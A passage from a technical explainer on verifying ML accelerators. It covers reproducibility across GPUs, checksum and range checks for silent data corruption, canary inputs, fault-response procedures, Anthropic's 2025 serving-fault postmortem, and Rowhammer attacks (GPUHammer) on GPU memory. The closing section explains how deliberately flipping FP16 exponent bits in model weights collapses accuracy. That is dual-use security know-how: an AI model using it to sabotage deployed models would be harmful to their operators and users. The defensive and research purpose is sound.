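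Batch size is the hardest condition to control on a live server. Batch-invariant routines remove its effect by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They are slower, though. In another test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36.2 times for single matrix multiplications and proposes controlling how the server groups requests instead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the serving program SGLang has adopted batch-invariant routines.

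Different types of GPU can give exactly the same results if the software avoids their matrix units. Cooper and colleagues used only the ordinary multiply-and-add units, which follow IEEE 754, and fixed the order of every addition. The outputs of a model's linear layers were then identical on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases. With NVIDIA's library, no test case gave the same bits on all three GPUs. Their method leaves attention and some other steps unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that a whole model's outputs will match.

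| Comparison | What to require |
|---|---|
| Same GPU model, software, GPU split and batch size | Identical bits |
| Same GPU model, changing batch size | Identical bits, but only with batch-invariant routines |
| Different GPU models, ordinary libraries | Agreement within a tolerance |
| Different GPU models, fixed order on standard arithmetic units | Identical bits in the linear layers |
| Different number formats | Agreement within a tolerance, and similar task scores |

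Checking that results are exactly equal is a better test for a defective device than checking that they agree within a tolerance, which can hide a small error. Operators also replay training steps on suspect chips and check that the results match exactly. Copies of a chip share its design errors, so the engineer should also compare the results from one copy with an independent reference.

### Setting up the comparison

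The reference should be simple and slow, such as an FP32 version of the model on an ordinary processor. If the accelerator uses 8-bit integers, the engineer also needs a reference that imitates the 8-bit calculation. If the accelerator's results differ from the 8-bit reference, the cause is probably the chip or its software. The difference between the two references shows how much accuracy the model loses when it is converted to 8-bit integers.

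Cankaya's emulator is an unusually exact reference that runs on a CPU and imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. For one attention block of a small Qwen model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared.

Both devices must receive the same bytes after any preprocessing. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a test in which five phones classified the same photographs. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other but not with the other three. The differences disappeared with PNG images, so the likely cause was how the phones decoded JPEG files. Cooper and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model whose standard prompt includes the date. Tests that ran past midnight used different prompts, which alone made up to 37.6% of the answers diverge.

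The test inputs should include ordinary examples, cases where the decision is close, and extreme values. They should cover every batch size and input length the application will use, because these determine which routines run.

The engineer then compares the results layer by layer. Giving each layer the same input it received in the reference run shows whether that layer is wrong, while running the whole model shows how errors build up. For a language model, both devices should process the same fixed text. Otherwise, their inputs will differ after the first token on which they disagree.

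At the output, the engineer should compare all the scores, not just the top answer. If the devices choose different tokens, the engineer should check how close the top two tokens were on the reference device. A switch between tokens at 46.65% and 46.64% is normal, but a switch away from a token at 95% needs an explanation. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares five serving programs by the position of the first different token, and finds that reasoning models diverge much earlier than others. That position alone is therefore a poor basis for passing or failing a device.

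### Tolerances and the drift they hide

Engineers should base the tolerance on measurements from devices they believe to be healthy. Cooper and colleagues compared FP32 results from NVIDIA's library on different GPU models. In the cases that didn't match exactly, 88–99% of the values differed, but the largest differences were only 0.00003% to 0.0005% of the output's scale. All these GPUs would have passed with a tolerance of 0.001%, so 1% would be a thousand times looser than necessary. BF16 needs a much wider tolerance because it rounds more coarsely.

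The engineer should also introduce errors deliberately to check that the tolerance catches them. Suppose a chip drops one product from a sum of 4,096 products of similar size and random sign. The total is typically about 64 times as large as one product, so the error changes it by about 1.6%. A 1% tolerance would usually catch the error, but a 5% tolerance would usually miss it. Thinking Machines Lab warns against loosening the tolerance just because a test fails.

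Even a well-chosen tolerance can hide a small error that is always in the same direction. Suppose healthy devices differ by about 0.5% per value at random, and the engineer allows 2%. A chip whose results are all 0.2% too small would pass. But if the random differences are independent, their average over 10,000 values is about 0.005%, so an average of −0.2% would be easy to detect.

Task-level tests show whether the remaining differences matter, and they are far more sensitive if both devices answer the same questions. If a classifier labels 79% of 5,000 images correctly and each device sees different images, chance alone would typically make their scores differ by 0.8 points. With the same images, the engineer can compare the devices using only the images that one got right and the other got wrong. If the new device got 60 of these wrong and 40 right, it got 20 fewer images right overall,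 which lowers its score by 0.4 points. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 10 images, so a difference of 20 is worth investigating.

### Accuracy on phone and embedded chips

Results from small accelerators can differ by much more than rounding in BF16 would suggest. In *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran three vision models on four embedded chips, using the same 5,000 test images for each task. They first converted each model to 8-bit integers with few optional settings, then repeated the tests with each vendor's recommended software. The table gives the accuracy scores, out of 100, for detecting objects and for locating people's joints.

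| Chip | Objects, plain conversion | Objects, vendor's software | Joints, plain conversion | Joints, vendor's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 reference | 45.16 | – | 59.39 | – |
| Hailo-8 | 41.68 | 39.21 | 49.67 | 48.29 |
| Hailo-10H | 42.39 | 42.80 | 50.58 | 47.84 |
| DX-M1 | 44.75 | 43.69 | 58.47 | 58.54 |
| Regulus | 43.90 | 43.38 | 56.25 | 56.66 |

With plain conversion, accuracy at locating joints fell by almost 10 points on the Hailo-8 but by less than 1 on the DX-M1. The vendors' software made the models faster in all 12 combinations of chip and model, but lowered accuracy in eight. Testing only an image classifier would have missed most of the accuracy loss, because the classifier scored between 77.42% and 78.96% in every test, close to the reference score of 79.06%. An engineer should therefore test the model that will run on the chip.

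Each vendor's compiler converted the models in its own way, so the study can't separate the effects of the hardware from those of the software. These losses therefore don't show that the chips are defective. But whichever caused it, a 10-point loss is unacceptable to someone who must show that moving a model to another chip adds no faults.

Earlier phone tests also found that the effect depends on the model. In *Deep Learning on Mobile Devices Through Neural Processing Units and Edge Computing* (2021), one network kept its accuracy when run on a phone's neural processor instead of its CPU, while another lost 30%. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the processor's use of FP16 for every operation and intermediate result. In *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020), by contrast, a single model was equally accurate on four phones, and its accuracy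 differed only slightly on a fifth.

### The faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and aims for the same quality on each. In August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is the most detailed public account of deployment causing errors in a model's answers while its weights were intact.

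One fault, unrelated to arithmetic, sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another fault, a wrong setting on TPU servers, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. A few users who asked questions in English saw Thai characters in the answer.

The remaining fault came from XLA, the compiler for TPUs. Before choosing a token, the program discards all but the most probable candidates. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler was allowed to convert some operations to FP32 because the TPU runs them faster in that format. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3008, FP32 ranks the first one higher, but BF16 rounds both to the same number. Steps that used different formats could therefore rank different tokens first, and the program sometimes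 discarded the most probable token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different error. The program used a fast, approximate routine to find the most probable tokens. The routine was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens, but after compilation it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked correctly on CPUs.

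The error also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Adding code to inspect intermediate values can therefore hide a compiler fault. A layer-by-layer comparison is still useful, but the engineer must also test the exact program that users will get.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had released changes to small groups first. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. Noise could plausibly have hidden the problem, because a score of about 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points, while a fault that spoils 0.8% of answers lowers the score by at most 0.8 points.

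A narrower test could have been far more sensitive. The selection routine must always keep the most probable token on the list, so an engineer can run it on stored probabilities at every batch size and check whether it ever drops that token. Anthropic switched to an exact routine, moved some operations to FP32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and planned to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

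### Testing whether two providers serve the same model

A customer who uses a model over the internet usually sees only its answers, not its weights or intermediate values. One statistical test for this situation, model equality testing, compares the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model to check whether both sets could come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected a range of changes with a median power of 77.4%, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). In a typical case, it would therefore miss the change about once in four tests.

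*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses the risk that a provider might recognise an audit by its unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model. The test uses natural prompts and ranks the provider's single answer to each among several from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

Normal differences between chips and serving software can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore bases its alarm threshold on a range of legitimate set-ups.

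Passing such a test is weak evidence that a provider is serving the right model and, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), doesn't certify it. The paper applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. The method flagged GPT-5 at one reseller but found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro at any of the three on a mathematics test.

These tests also need a trusted copy of the model. Without one, a customer of a closed model can only compare the provider's current answers with earlier ones. If the provider cooperates, the customer can use a stronger method, TOPLOC, in which the provider supplies short fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. Checking these fingerprints reveals a changed model, prompt or number format, while allowing for rounding differences. An engineer who controls both machines can compare the scores directly instead.

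### Verifying a design before manufacture

Chip designers try to find arithmetic errors before the first chip is made. Their methods don't cover defects in individual chips or errors in the compiler, so a TPU with a perfect design would still have run Anthropic's incorrectly compiled routine.

A common approach is to write a bit-exact software model, which predicts every bit of the output, and compare it with a simulation of the circuit. But AMD doesn't document how its matrix units round, so Khattak and colleagues inferred the rules from the units' outputs on carefully chosen inputs. They then built a model, compared it with real GPUs and corrected it whenever the results differed. The final versions matched the hardware on 10 million sets of random inputs.

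Ten million random tests have only a 1% chance of finding an error that affects one set of inputs in a billion. Testing every combination of four pairs of FP16 numbers and an FP32 starting value is impossible, since there are 2^160.

A formal proof covers all the inputs without trying them one by one. A program called a solver treats each input bit as an unknown and searches for values that make the circuit and its specification give different outputs. If it can show that no such values exist, the two are equivalent. *TensorLift* (2026) reports such a proof for the multiply-and-add unit of the Gemmini accelerator. The proof covers 2^60 input combinations and took about 25 milliseconds, whereas trying them all at a billion per second would take 36 years. Gemmini has a grid of these units, all identical, so one proof covers the whole grid.

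Proofs about floating-point circuits are harder because the circuits also have to align and round numbers. *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) compares an FP32 adder with a trusted reference design by splitting the problem into smaller steps. The method found errors that the researchers had planted, but they haven't yet tried it on multipliers or dividers. This kind of proof would also miss a mistake present in both designs.

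Self-consistency checking does not need a specification. A method called A-QED uses a solver to search for any sequence in which identical inputs give different outputs. For example, an accelerator that fails to clear a buffer between images may process an image correctly the first time but wrongly when the same image follows a different one. The method works for accelerators that should treat each task independently of earlier ones.

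The original A-QED couldn't handle large designs. It ran for 12 hours on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator with about 16 million logic gates, without finishing. Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, therefore split designs into smaller blocks and checked each separately. They tested 109 faulty versions of various accelerators, with real errors such as wrong memory addresses and missing initial values. With some additional checks, the method found every error that conventional simulation had found. For NVDLA, it took one person-month of work instead of nine.

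In the large version of NVDLA, consistency checks found 11 errors, taking little more than a minute per error on average. Checks against a specification found 12, including six that the consistency checks also found. Across all the designs, the consistency checks missed 20 of the 46 errors found with a specification. This is to be expected, because some errors give the same wrong answer every time, as the early Pentium's division flaw did.

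The researchers also could not look for errors that would make NVDLA hang. Such errors usually come from a chip's parallel operation, which the researchers removed when they translated the design by hand into a sequential program.

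## Checking calculations while the model runs

A cosmic ray can corrupt one multiplication without damaging the chip. The next self-test will pass and the weights will still match their digest, although the model may already have given a wrong answer. Only a check on the live calculation can detect such a fault. Running everything twice would roughly double the computation, so engineers look for checks that need less. Much of the research concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation.

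### Checksums for matrix multiplication

In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham described algorithm-based fault tolerance, which predicts what the rows and columns of a matrix product should add up to. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The check takes four steps:

1. Add up each column of A, which gives 4 and 6.
2. Multiply these sums by B. The results, 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72, are the column sums that the product should have.
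3. Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by these sums. The results, 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93, are the row sums that the product should have.
4. Calculate the product, add up its rows and columns, and compare the sums with the predictions.

The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The table shows what happens if a fault turns the 50 into 58.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Predicted row sum |
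|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Predicted column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The second column and the second row both fail the check, so the error is in the entry where they cross. Both sums are 8 too high, so the chip can subtract 8 from that entry without repeating the multiplication.

Row checks can also locate the error without column checks. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) adds a second sum, with each value multiplied by its column number. For the second row, this sum should be 43×1 + 50×2 = 143 but is 159, a difference of 16. Dividing 16 by the difference in the plain sum, 8, gives 2, the column of the error.

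The repair works only if a row contains a single error. Suppose the first and third values in a row of three are each 8 too high. The plain sum is off by 16 and the weighted sum by 8×1 + 8×3 = 32. Since 32 ÷ 16 = 2, the program subtracts 16 from the second value, which was correct. Both sums now match, but all three values are wrong. The defects that Tung and colleagues simulated each corrupted thousands of values, so recalculating the product is safer than repairing it.

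Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, while each set of predictions takes only 17 million. The overhead is larger than these counts suggest because the chip also reads and adds up the results. Gao and colleagues measured an average overhead of 11.98% on Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of about 6–13% for three Qwen models on NVIDIA's L40S GPU, not counting the time to calculate thresholds.

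In a neural network, B usually holds weights, so the developer can compute its row sums once from verified weights and store them. The row check can then also detect a weight that changes later in memory. If the chip instead computes the sums from the weights it is using, a wrong weight changes the predicted and actual row sums equally, and the check passes. The row check also suits a language model writing for a single user, because A then has only one row and predicting column sums would mean repeating the whole multiplication.

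### Rounding and false alarms

With integers, the prediction and the sum should match exactly, so any difference means there was an error. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes them differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the engineer has to choose how large a difference counts as an error.

A classical formula multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the format's rounding unit, but it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) reports results of about 0.0005 in FP32 and about 32 in BF16. The BF16 result is far above the limit, so the formula can't supply a usable threshold for that format.

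Khosla measured the rounding instead. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random BF16 matrices and recorded about 80 million row differences. He fitted a statistical curve to the largest differences to estimate a threshold that would cause one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in completed matrix products, with 200 trials for each entry in the table.

| Bits flipped in the result | Detected with one flip | Detected with four flips |
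|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% | 12% |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the check detected 76% of single exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. Some misses occurred because a typical value in these products is around 20, whose top exponent bit is already 1. Flipping that bit turns the value almost to zero, and the loss of one value can go undetected in a sum of 4,096.

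These rates may not apply to other chips. Khosla used one NVIDIA T4, which has no BF16 hardware, and he warns against using his threshold elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues estimate the rounding difference from the mean, smallest and largest values in each row. In BF16, their thresholds were 48–158 times the actual rounding difference, compared with 300–4,233 times for an older method. On random matrices, they detected every flip they tested in the top four exponent bits, but at most 20% of those in the lowest. Larger matrices made detection harder. For one type of data, the detection rate for flips in the third-lowest exponent bit fell from 73% to zero when the matrices grew to 4,096 rows and columns. Dividing a large product into blocks and checking each one reduces this problem.

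Checking earlier also helps. Many accelerators add up 16-bit products in FP32 and round only the final result to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues calculate that a check before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check afterward can. However, checking at that point requires changing the multiplication routine itself.

The threshold determines how often healthy hardware raises an alarm. A language model with 32 layers and seven weight multiplications per layer performs 224 of them for each token. At one false alarm per million multiplications, an alarm occurs about every 4,500 tokens. That is tolerable if the server only repeats one multiplication, but not if it discards the answer or quarantines the GPU. Gao and colleagues saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. This only shows that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which could still mean an alarm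 every 150 tokens.

A higher threshold misses more errors, but most of these are small and harmless. *ReaLM* (2025) therefore tolerates errors that are small or rare enough, which avoids unnecessary recalculation. Khosla notes that *ReaLM*'s thresholds permit a 0.5% loss of accuracy, so they don't suit someone who must show that the hardware adds no faults.

Small errors can still change an answer. Altenbernd and colleagues found that flips in low-order bits sometimes escaped the check and altered the text, partly because the KV cache kept the wrong values for later tokens. More worrying evidence comes from a 2025 study, cited by Khosla, in which Jeffrey Ma and colleagues tried FP32 checksums on 15 faulty production machines. The checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them, apparently because the errors were small enough to pass as rounding. Tests with random bit flips may therefore overstate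 how well checksums work.

### Layers that need a different check

Checking only some layers saves time. Huang and colleagues placed checksums only on layers whose output is no larger than their input, because errors there did more damage. These layers accounted for about 31% of the matrix multiplication, and protecting them recovered 80–90% of the accuracy that three language models lost to injected bit flips. The time saved is estimated from the number of operations rather than measured.

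Attention is harder to protect because it combines two multiplications with softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and fast programs merge all three steps into one routine. Altenbernd and colleagues left attention out of their tests for this reason. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a single checksum for the whole attention calculation. It adds 5.3% to the area of an attention accelerator and less than 1.9% to its energy use, but it needs new hardware.

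### Limits on the size of values

A simpler check looks for values that are too large. Each number in a product comes from one row of A and one column of B, and it can't exceed the length of the row times the length of the column. The row (3, 4) has a length of 5 and the column (6, 8) has a length of 10, so the limit is 50. The correct value is also 50, so the check would accept it but would catch an incorrect value of 58.

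The limit is this tight only because the row and the column point in the same direction. With 4,096 numbers of random sign, a typical result is about 1/64 of the limit, so an error usually has to make a value dozens of times larger before the check can detect it. Altenbernd and colleagues also use one limit for the whole product, which is looser still because it is based on the longest row and the longest column.

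Even so, the limit did well in their tests on four language models with 7–8 billion parameters. The tests flipped bits in 1 to 256 values within a small patch of a layer's output. The limit was 99% as effective as checksums at detecting these faults, which doesn't mean that either method caught 99% of harmful faults. The limit added less than 5% to the running time, and neither method raised a false alarm.

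The limit was only 55% as effective as checksums in the router of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. The router has just eight outputs, which probably allows a tighter checksum threshold but doesn't tighten the limit.

Random exponent flips often produce huge values, which this kind of check can catch. Hardware defects may behave differently. In the gate-level simulations, about half the corrupted values had turned to zero, which the check would miss. A checksum is more likely to catch these faults, because zeroing a whole patch of values usually changes the sum.

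Engineers can also set limits from the values a model normally produces. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records the range of values in vulnerable layers while the model generates its first token, then doubles this range and applies it to the following tokens. It moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit and replaces NaN with zero. In seven language models with one or two flipped bits in a layer's output, this reduced wrong answers by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time.

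Earlier methods measured the range on a training dataset, which could take up to 217.5 hours on one A100 GPU. In a small test without any faults, limits set from the wrong dataset spoiled 1.09–1.81% of one model's correct answers. An injected fault typically spoiled 0.92–3.03% of answers in unprotected models, but real faults affect very few answers, so badly chosen limits would cause far more errors than they prevent. Software that corrects values should count its corrections, because otherwise it can hide a defective chip.

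Angione and colleagues tested whether the maximum, mean or sum of the first layer's outputs could reveal faults in vision networks. They flipped single bits in the weight registers of a simulated grid of multipliers running two small image classifiers. Each measure detected 96–98% of the faults that changed the predicted label, with negligible extra calculation. The faults affected only the first layer, so the results don't show how well the measures would detect faults in later layers.

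Each threshold was the highest value among 10,000 fault-free images, so a new image of the same kind should exceed it about once in 10,000 times. At 30 frames per second, that would be a false alarm about every five and a half minutes.

The same idea can protect stored numbers. *RangeGuard* (2026) uses the GPU memory set aside for check bits to record the approximate range of each value. It corrects errors that move a value into another range and ignores smaller ones. With this protection, the small language model Llama-3.2-1B kept working normally with one wrong bit in a million, although a single flipped bit in a critical position can badly damage the model when it is unprotected. Because *RangeGuard* leaves small errors in place, the weights might no longer match an exact digest.

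### NaN and infinity

Checking for NaN and infinity takes little computation and needs no calibration, but only 1.01% of corrupted values in the gate-level simulations were NaN or infinity. Even flipping the top exponent bit usually produces an ordinary number. In FP16, this flip turns most values between 1 and 2, or between −2 and −1, into NaN, but Sun, Zhu and colleagues found few values in these ranges in the layers where faults did the most damage.

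They also found that NaN values did less harm than huge values once the software had replaced the NaNs with zero. Language models have connections that carry data around each block of layers, so most of the information survives when one block's output is lost.

A small programming mistake can make the check miss NaN ("not a number") values. Comparing NaN with a threshold always gives "false", so a program that raises an alarm only when a difference exceeds the threshold will ignore NaN. Khosla found this mistake in his own analysis, where it had lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points. The program should instead raise an alarm unless the difference is within the threshold.

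### Repeating the calculation

Repeating a calculation can detect small errors, zeros and faults in attention, which the checks that need less computation often miss. Doran and Veljanovska distinguish between repeating a calculation on the same unit and running it on two separate units.

Running a calculation twice on the same unit takes at least twice as long as running it once. A particle strike is unlikely to affect both runs, so the results will differ. But a permanent defect can produce the same wrong result twice. Intermittent faults are often easier to catch than permanent ones, because the error may not recur in the second run.

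Two units running the same calculation don't share a manufacturing defect, though they can share a design error. If one fails, the other can continue at reduced capacity. Lockstep circuits compare the two results in hardware, while separate accelerators have to wait for each other before comparing them. A GPU has many processor blocks, so software can run the second copy of the calculation on different blocks of the same chip.

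Gao and colleagues put the overhead of running every calculation twice at over 200%, although a second run should add only about 100%. The overhead can be lower during training, because many training systems already recalculate intermediate values to save memory. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses this recalculation and idle GPU time to run every operation twice with an overhead of only 3–14%. A model answering questions doesn't normally recalculate its intermediate values, so this method wouldn't save as much.

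Huang and colleagues have the model read the prompt once, generate the first token of its answer twice and start again if the two copies differ. This does not protect later tokens. When the researchers flipped bits in intermediate values while the model read the prompt and generated the first token, the comparison detected 82.20% of the faults that reduced accuracy. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the KV cache, which the model used for both copies. The first token took 3.37% longer to appear.

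Sun, Zhu and colleagues conclude instead that faults during the first token hardly matter, but the two studies used different tasks. Huang and colleagues saw a large effect on yes-or-no questions, where the first token can be the whole answer. Sun, Zhu and colleagues generated 60 or 180 tokens per answer, so generating the first token took less than 9% of the time, and it was often an unimportant word like "the". They also replaced any NaN with zero. Repeating the first token therefore makes most sense for short answers.

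A server can instead repeat a random sample of answers on another GPU. Suppose a defective GPU gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and the server repeats 1% of its answers. The first mismatch appears after 100,000 answers on average. At ten answers per second, that takes about 2.8 hours, during which about 100 users receive a wrong answer. Comparing answers is simplest if the operator has set up the two GPUs to give identical bits.

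### Canary inputs

A canary input, such as a test image for a vision network, is an input whose correct output the developer has stored. The system runs it through the model from time to time and compares the result with the stored output. A canary uses the same weights and routines as real requests, so it can also reveal a bad software update or a corrupted weight. For a language model, comparing the scores of all tokens is more sensitive than comparing the text.

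*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) applies the idea to a grid of multipliers. Each time the grid loads new weights, it runs four known inputs and compares the outputs with stored sums. An input of all ones makes each column output the sum of its weights, so a column with the weights 6 and 8 should give 14. The next test should output the same number with every bit inverted, so a bit stuck at 0 or 1 shows up in one of the two tests. The remaining tests check whether the grid selects the right inputs and passes them on correctly.

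In gate-level simulations with three image classifiers, these inputs detected about 94% of permanent stuck-at faults in a small grid of 8 by 8 units with 16-bit integers. The tests take only four clock cycles for each set of weights, but the 94% is a total over many sets. After the first layer of ResNet50, the tests had detected 88.7% of the faults, so a fault could spoil part of an answer before a later test found it.

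Like self-tests, canaries (test inputs with known correct outputs) miss transient faults. If a defective GPU corrupts one calculation in 1,000 at random, running one canary per 100 answers finds the defect as quickly as repeating 1% of answers, and doesn't require a second GPU. But if the defect appears only with certain data, a fixed canary may never trigger it. Operators should therefore use several different canaries and also repeat some real answers.

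### What to do when a check fails

The system should first hold back the suspect result and record the device, layer and type of error. The response then depends on what a second attempt shows:

1. Repeat the failed calculation, preferably on another unit. If the new result passes the check, the fault was probably transient or intermittent, and the work can continue.
2. If the check fails again, compare the weights with their digest and reload them if they differ.
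3. If the weights are correct, run a canary or compare the result with one from another unit.
4. If this confirms a fault, move the work and quarantine the device.
5. If no other unit is available in time, enter a safe state.

The comparison in step 3 matters because a false alarm can recur when the check is repeated. A healthy chip that performs the same additions in the same order gets the same rounding difference, and an unusual image exceeds the same limit again. Angione and colleagues propose halting the system if the check fails again. With their thresholds, this could halt a healthy car every few minutes. If a second unit produces exactly the same result, a false alarm is more likely than a hardware fault.

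An operator can usually reload the weights with no diagnosis beyond checking the digest. If the operator has no digests for individual parts of the model, *BitFlipScope* (2025) can locate damaged blocks by comparing the model's behaviour with that of a clean copy. Replacing the damaged weights restored full accuracy. Without a clean copy, the method can reduce the suspect block's influence, and doing so recovered over 80% of the lost performance. This is a stopgap, since the developer did not approve the altered model.

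Repeating one layer isn't always enough for a language model. If wrong values have already entered the KV cache, the server has to discard everything since the last successful check. *GhostServe* (Jayakody, Zhao and colleagues) saves copies of the cache so that a long answer can survive a fault. The server should save a copy only after the checks pass, because restoring a corrupted copy would bring the error back.

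### A chatbot server and a car

A delay is usually acceptable for a chatbot. If the server generates 50 tokens per second and has to restart a 2,000-token answer near the end, the user waits an extra 40 seconds. The server can avoid most of this delay by moving the text to a healthy GPU, which rebuilds the cache by reading the tokens together instead of generating them one by one. Many servers show each word as soon as the model produces it, so a check that runs only at the end is too late to keep users from seeing a wrong answer. The server should hold back each group of tokens until that group passes its checks.

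In the earlier car example, a wrong result became dangerous after 200 milliseconds, switching to a backup system took 50 milliseconds, and the network needed 25 milliseconds for each frame. If a check fails at the end of a frame, the car can repeat the frame and then run a known image, which brings the total for the three runs to 75 milliseconds. If both fail, the car reaches the backup after 125 milliseconds, which is within the deadline. The two extra runs mean skipping two camera frames. Any reloading of weights has to wait until after the switch.

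A chip that passes the known-image test can still be faulty, because the fault may depend on the data. If alarms continue over several frames, the car should switch anyway. Checking after the first layer lets the car start repeating a frame almost immediately, because that layer performs only about 1% of the operations in the networks that Angione and colleagues tested.

The safe state depends on what else can control the vehicle. Doran and Veljanovska describe brake systems that reset after an error and leave the driver in control. They consider a complete shutdown unsuitable for an accelerator with 128 processing units if only one has failed. A driverless car needs a second computer that can at least bring it to a stop.

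### Choosing the checks

Choosing a check should start with a fault-injection campaign on the specific model and chip. The engineer sorts the harmful faults by effect, estimates how often each kind occurs, and picks the lowest-overhead check that detects that kind.

| Fault found by injection | Cheapest suitable check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NaN or infinity | A search for these values | Almost all other errors |
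| Huge values | Limits on values | Zeros and small errors |
| Zeros or wrong ordinary numbers in a matrix product | Checksums | Errors as small as rounding |
| Wrong scores in an expert router | Checksums on the router | Errors below the threshold |
| Errors in attention or the choice of token | Repeating the work on another unit | Answers outside the repeated sample |
| Stuck bits in multipliers | Known inputs at each weight load | Faults that these inputs don't trigger |
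| Wrong weights | A digest of the weights | Changes since the last check |

Suppose the campaign finds 20 FIT of harmful faults: 12 FIT produce huge values, 6 FIT produce wrong ordinary numbers in matrix products, and 2 FIT affect attention. The budget allows 5 FIT. Limits that catch 93% of the huge values leave 8.8 FIT, which is over budget. Checksums that catch all the huge values and 75% of the ordinary errors leave 3.5 FIT, so they meet the budget without the limits. If the budget were 1 FIT, the faults in attention alone would exceed it, even with perfect checksums on the other layers.

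## Protecting weights against deliberately caused bit flips

A failure budget counts faults that happen by chance, but an attacker who wants a model to fail can also flip bits on purpose and target the ones that matter most. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine. In several demonstrations since 2025, an ordinary program running on a GPU changed data that it had no permission to write.

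### How memory accesses can flip bits

Most computer and accelerator memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Each time a program opens a row to read or write it, the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. If a program opens the same row often enough before the next refresh, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer.

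Newer memory tends to need fewer accesses before bits flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first flips took 139,000 accesses in an older type of computer memory (DDR3), 10,000 in its successor (DDR4) and 4,800 in a low-power type for mobile devices (LPDDR4).

### The first demonstration on a GPU

*GPUHammer*, by researchers at the University of Toronto, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card. The attack targeted NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, with error correction turned off. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, as customers of some cloud services do.

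The researchers could flip only eight bits in the four memory banks they tested, but these were enough to ruin five image classifiers with FP16 weights. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight reduced average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among the networks' 1,000 classes. A flip in a mantissa bit reduced it only to 71.24%.

These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. With one of the flips, the models lost over 99% of their accuracy after only eight attempts. FP32 models weren't seriously damaged because none of the eight flips matched the position of their top exponent bit, but the researchers expect a longer search to find one that does.

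Lin and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit. If the same is true of an FP16 model, about one random flip in 32 does serious damage. An attacker who can target that bit needs only about two tries on average, and can keep trying until one works.

The researchers told NVIDIA in January 2025. The company published its advice on 9 July, according to The Register's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025). NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025) calls Rowhammer an industry-wide DRAM issue. The Hacker News' *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that the company urged customers to switch on error correction and said the risk depends on the memory device, platform, design and settings.

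### From wrong weights to control of the host

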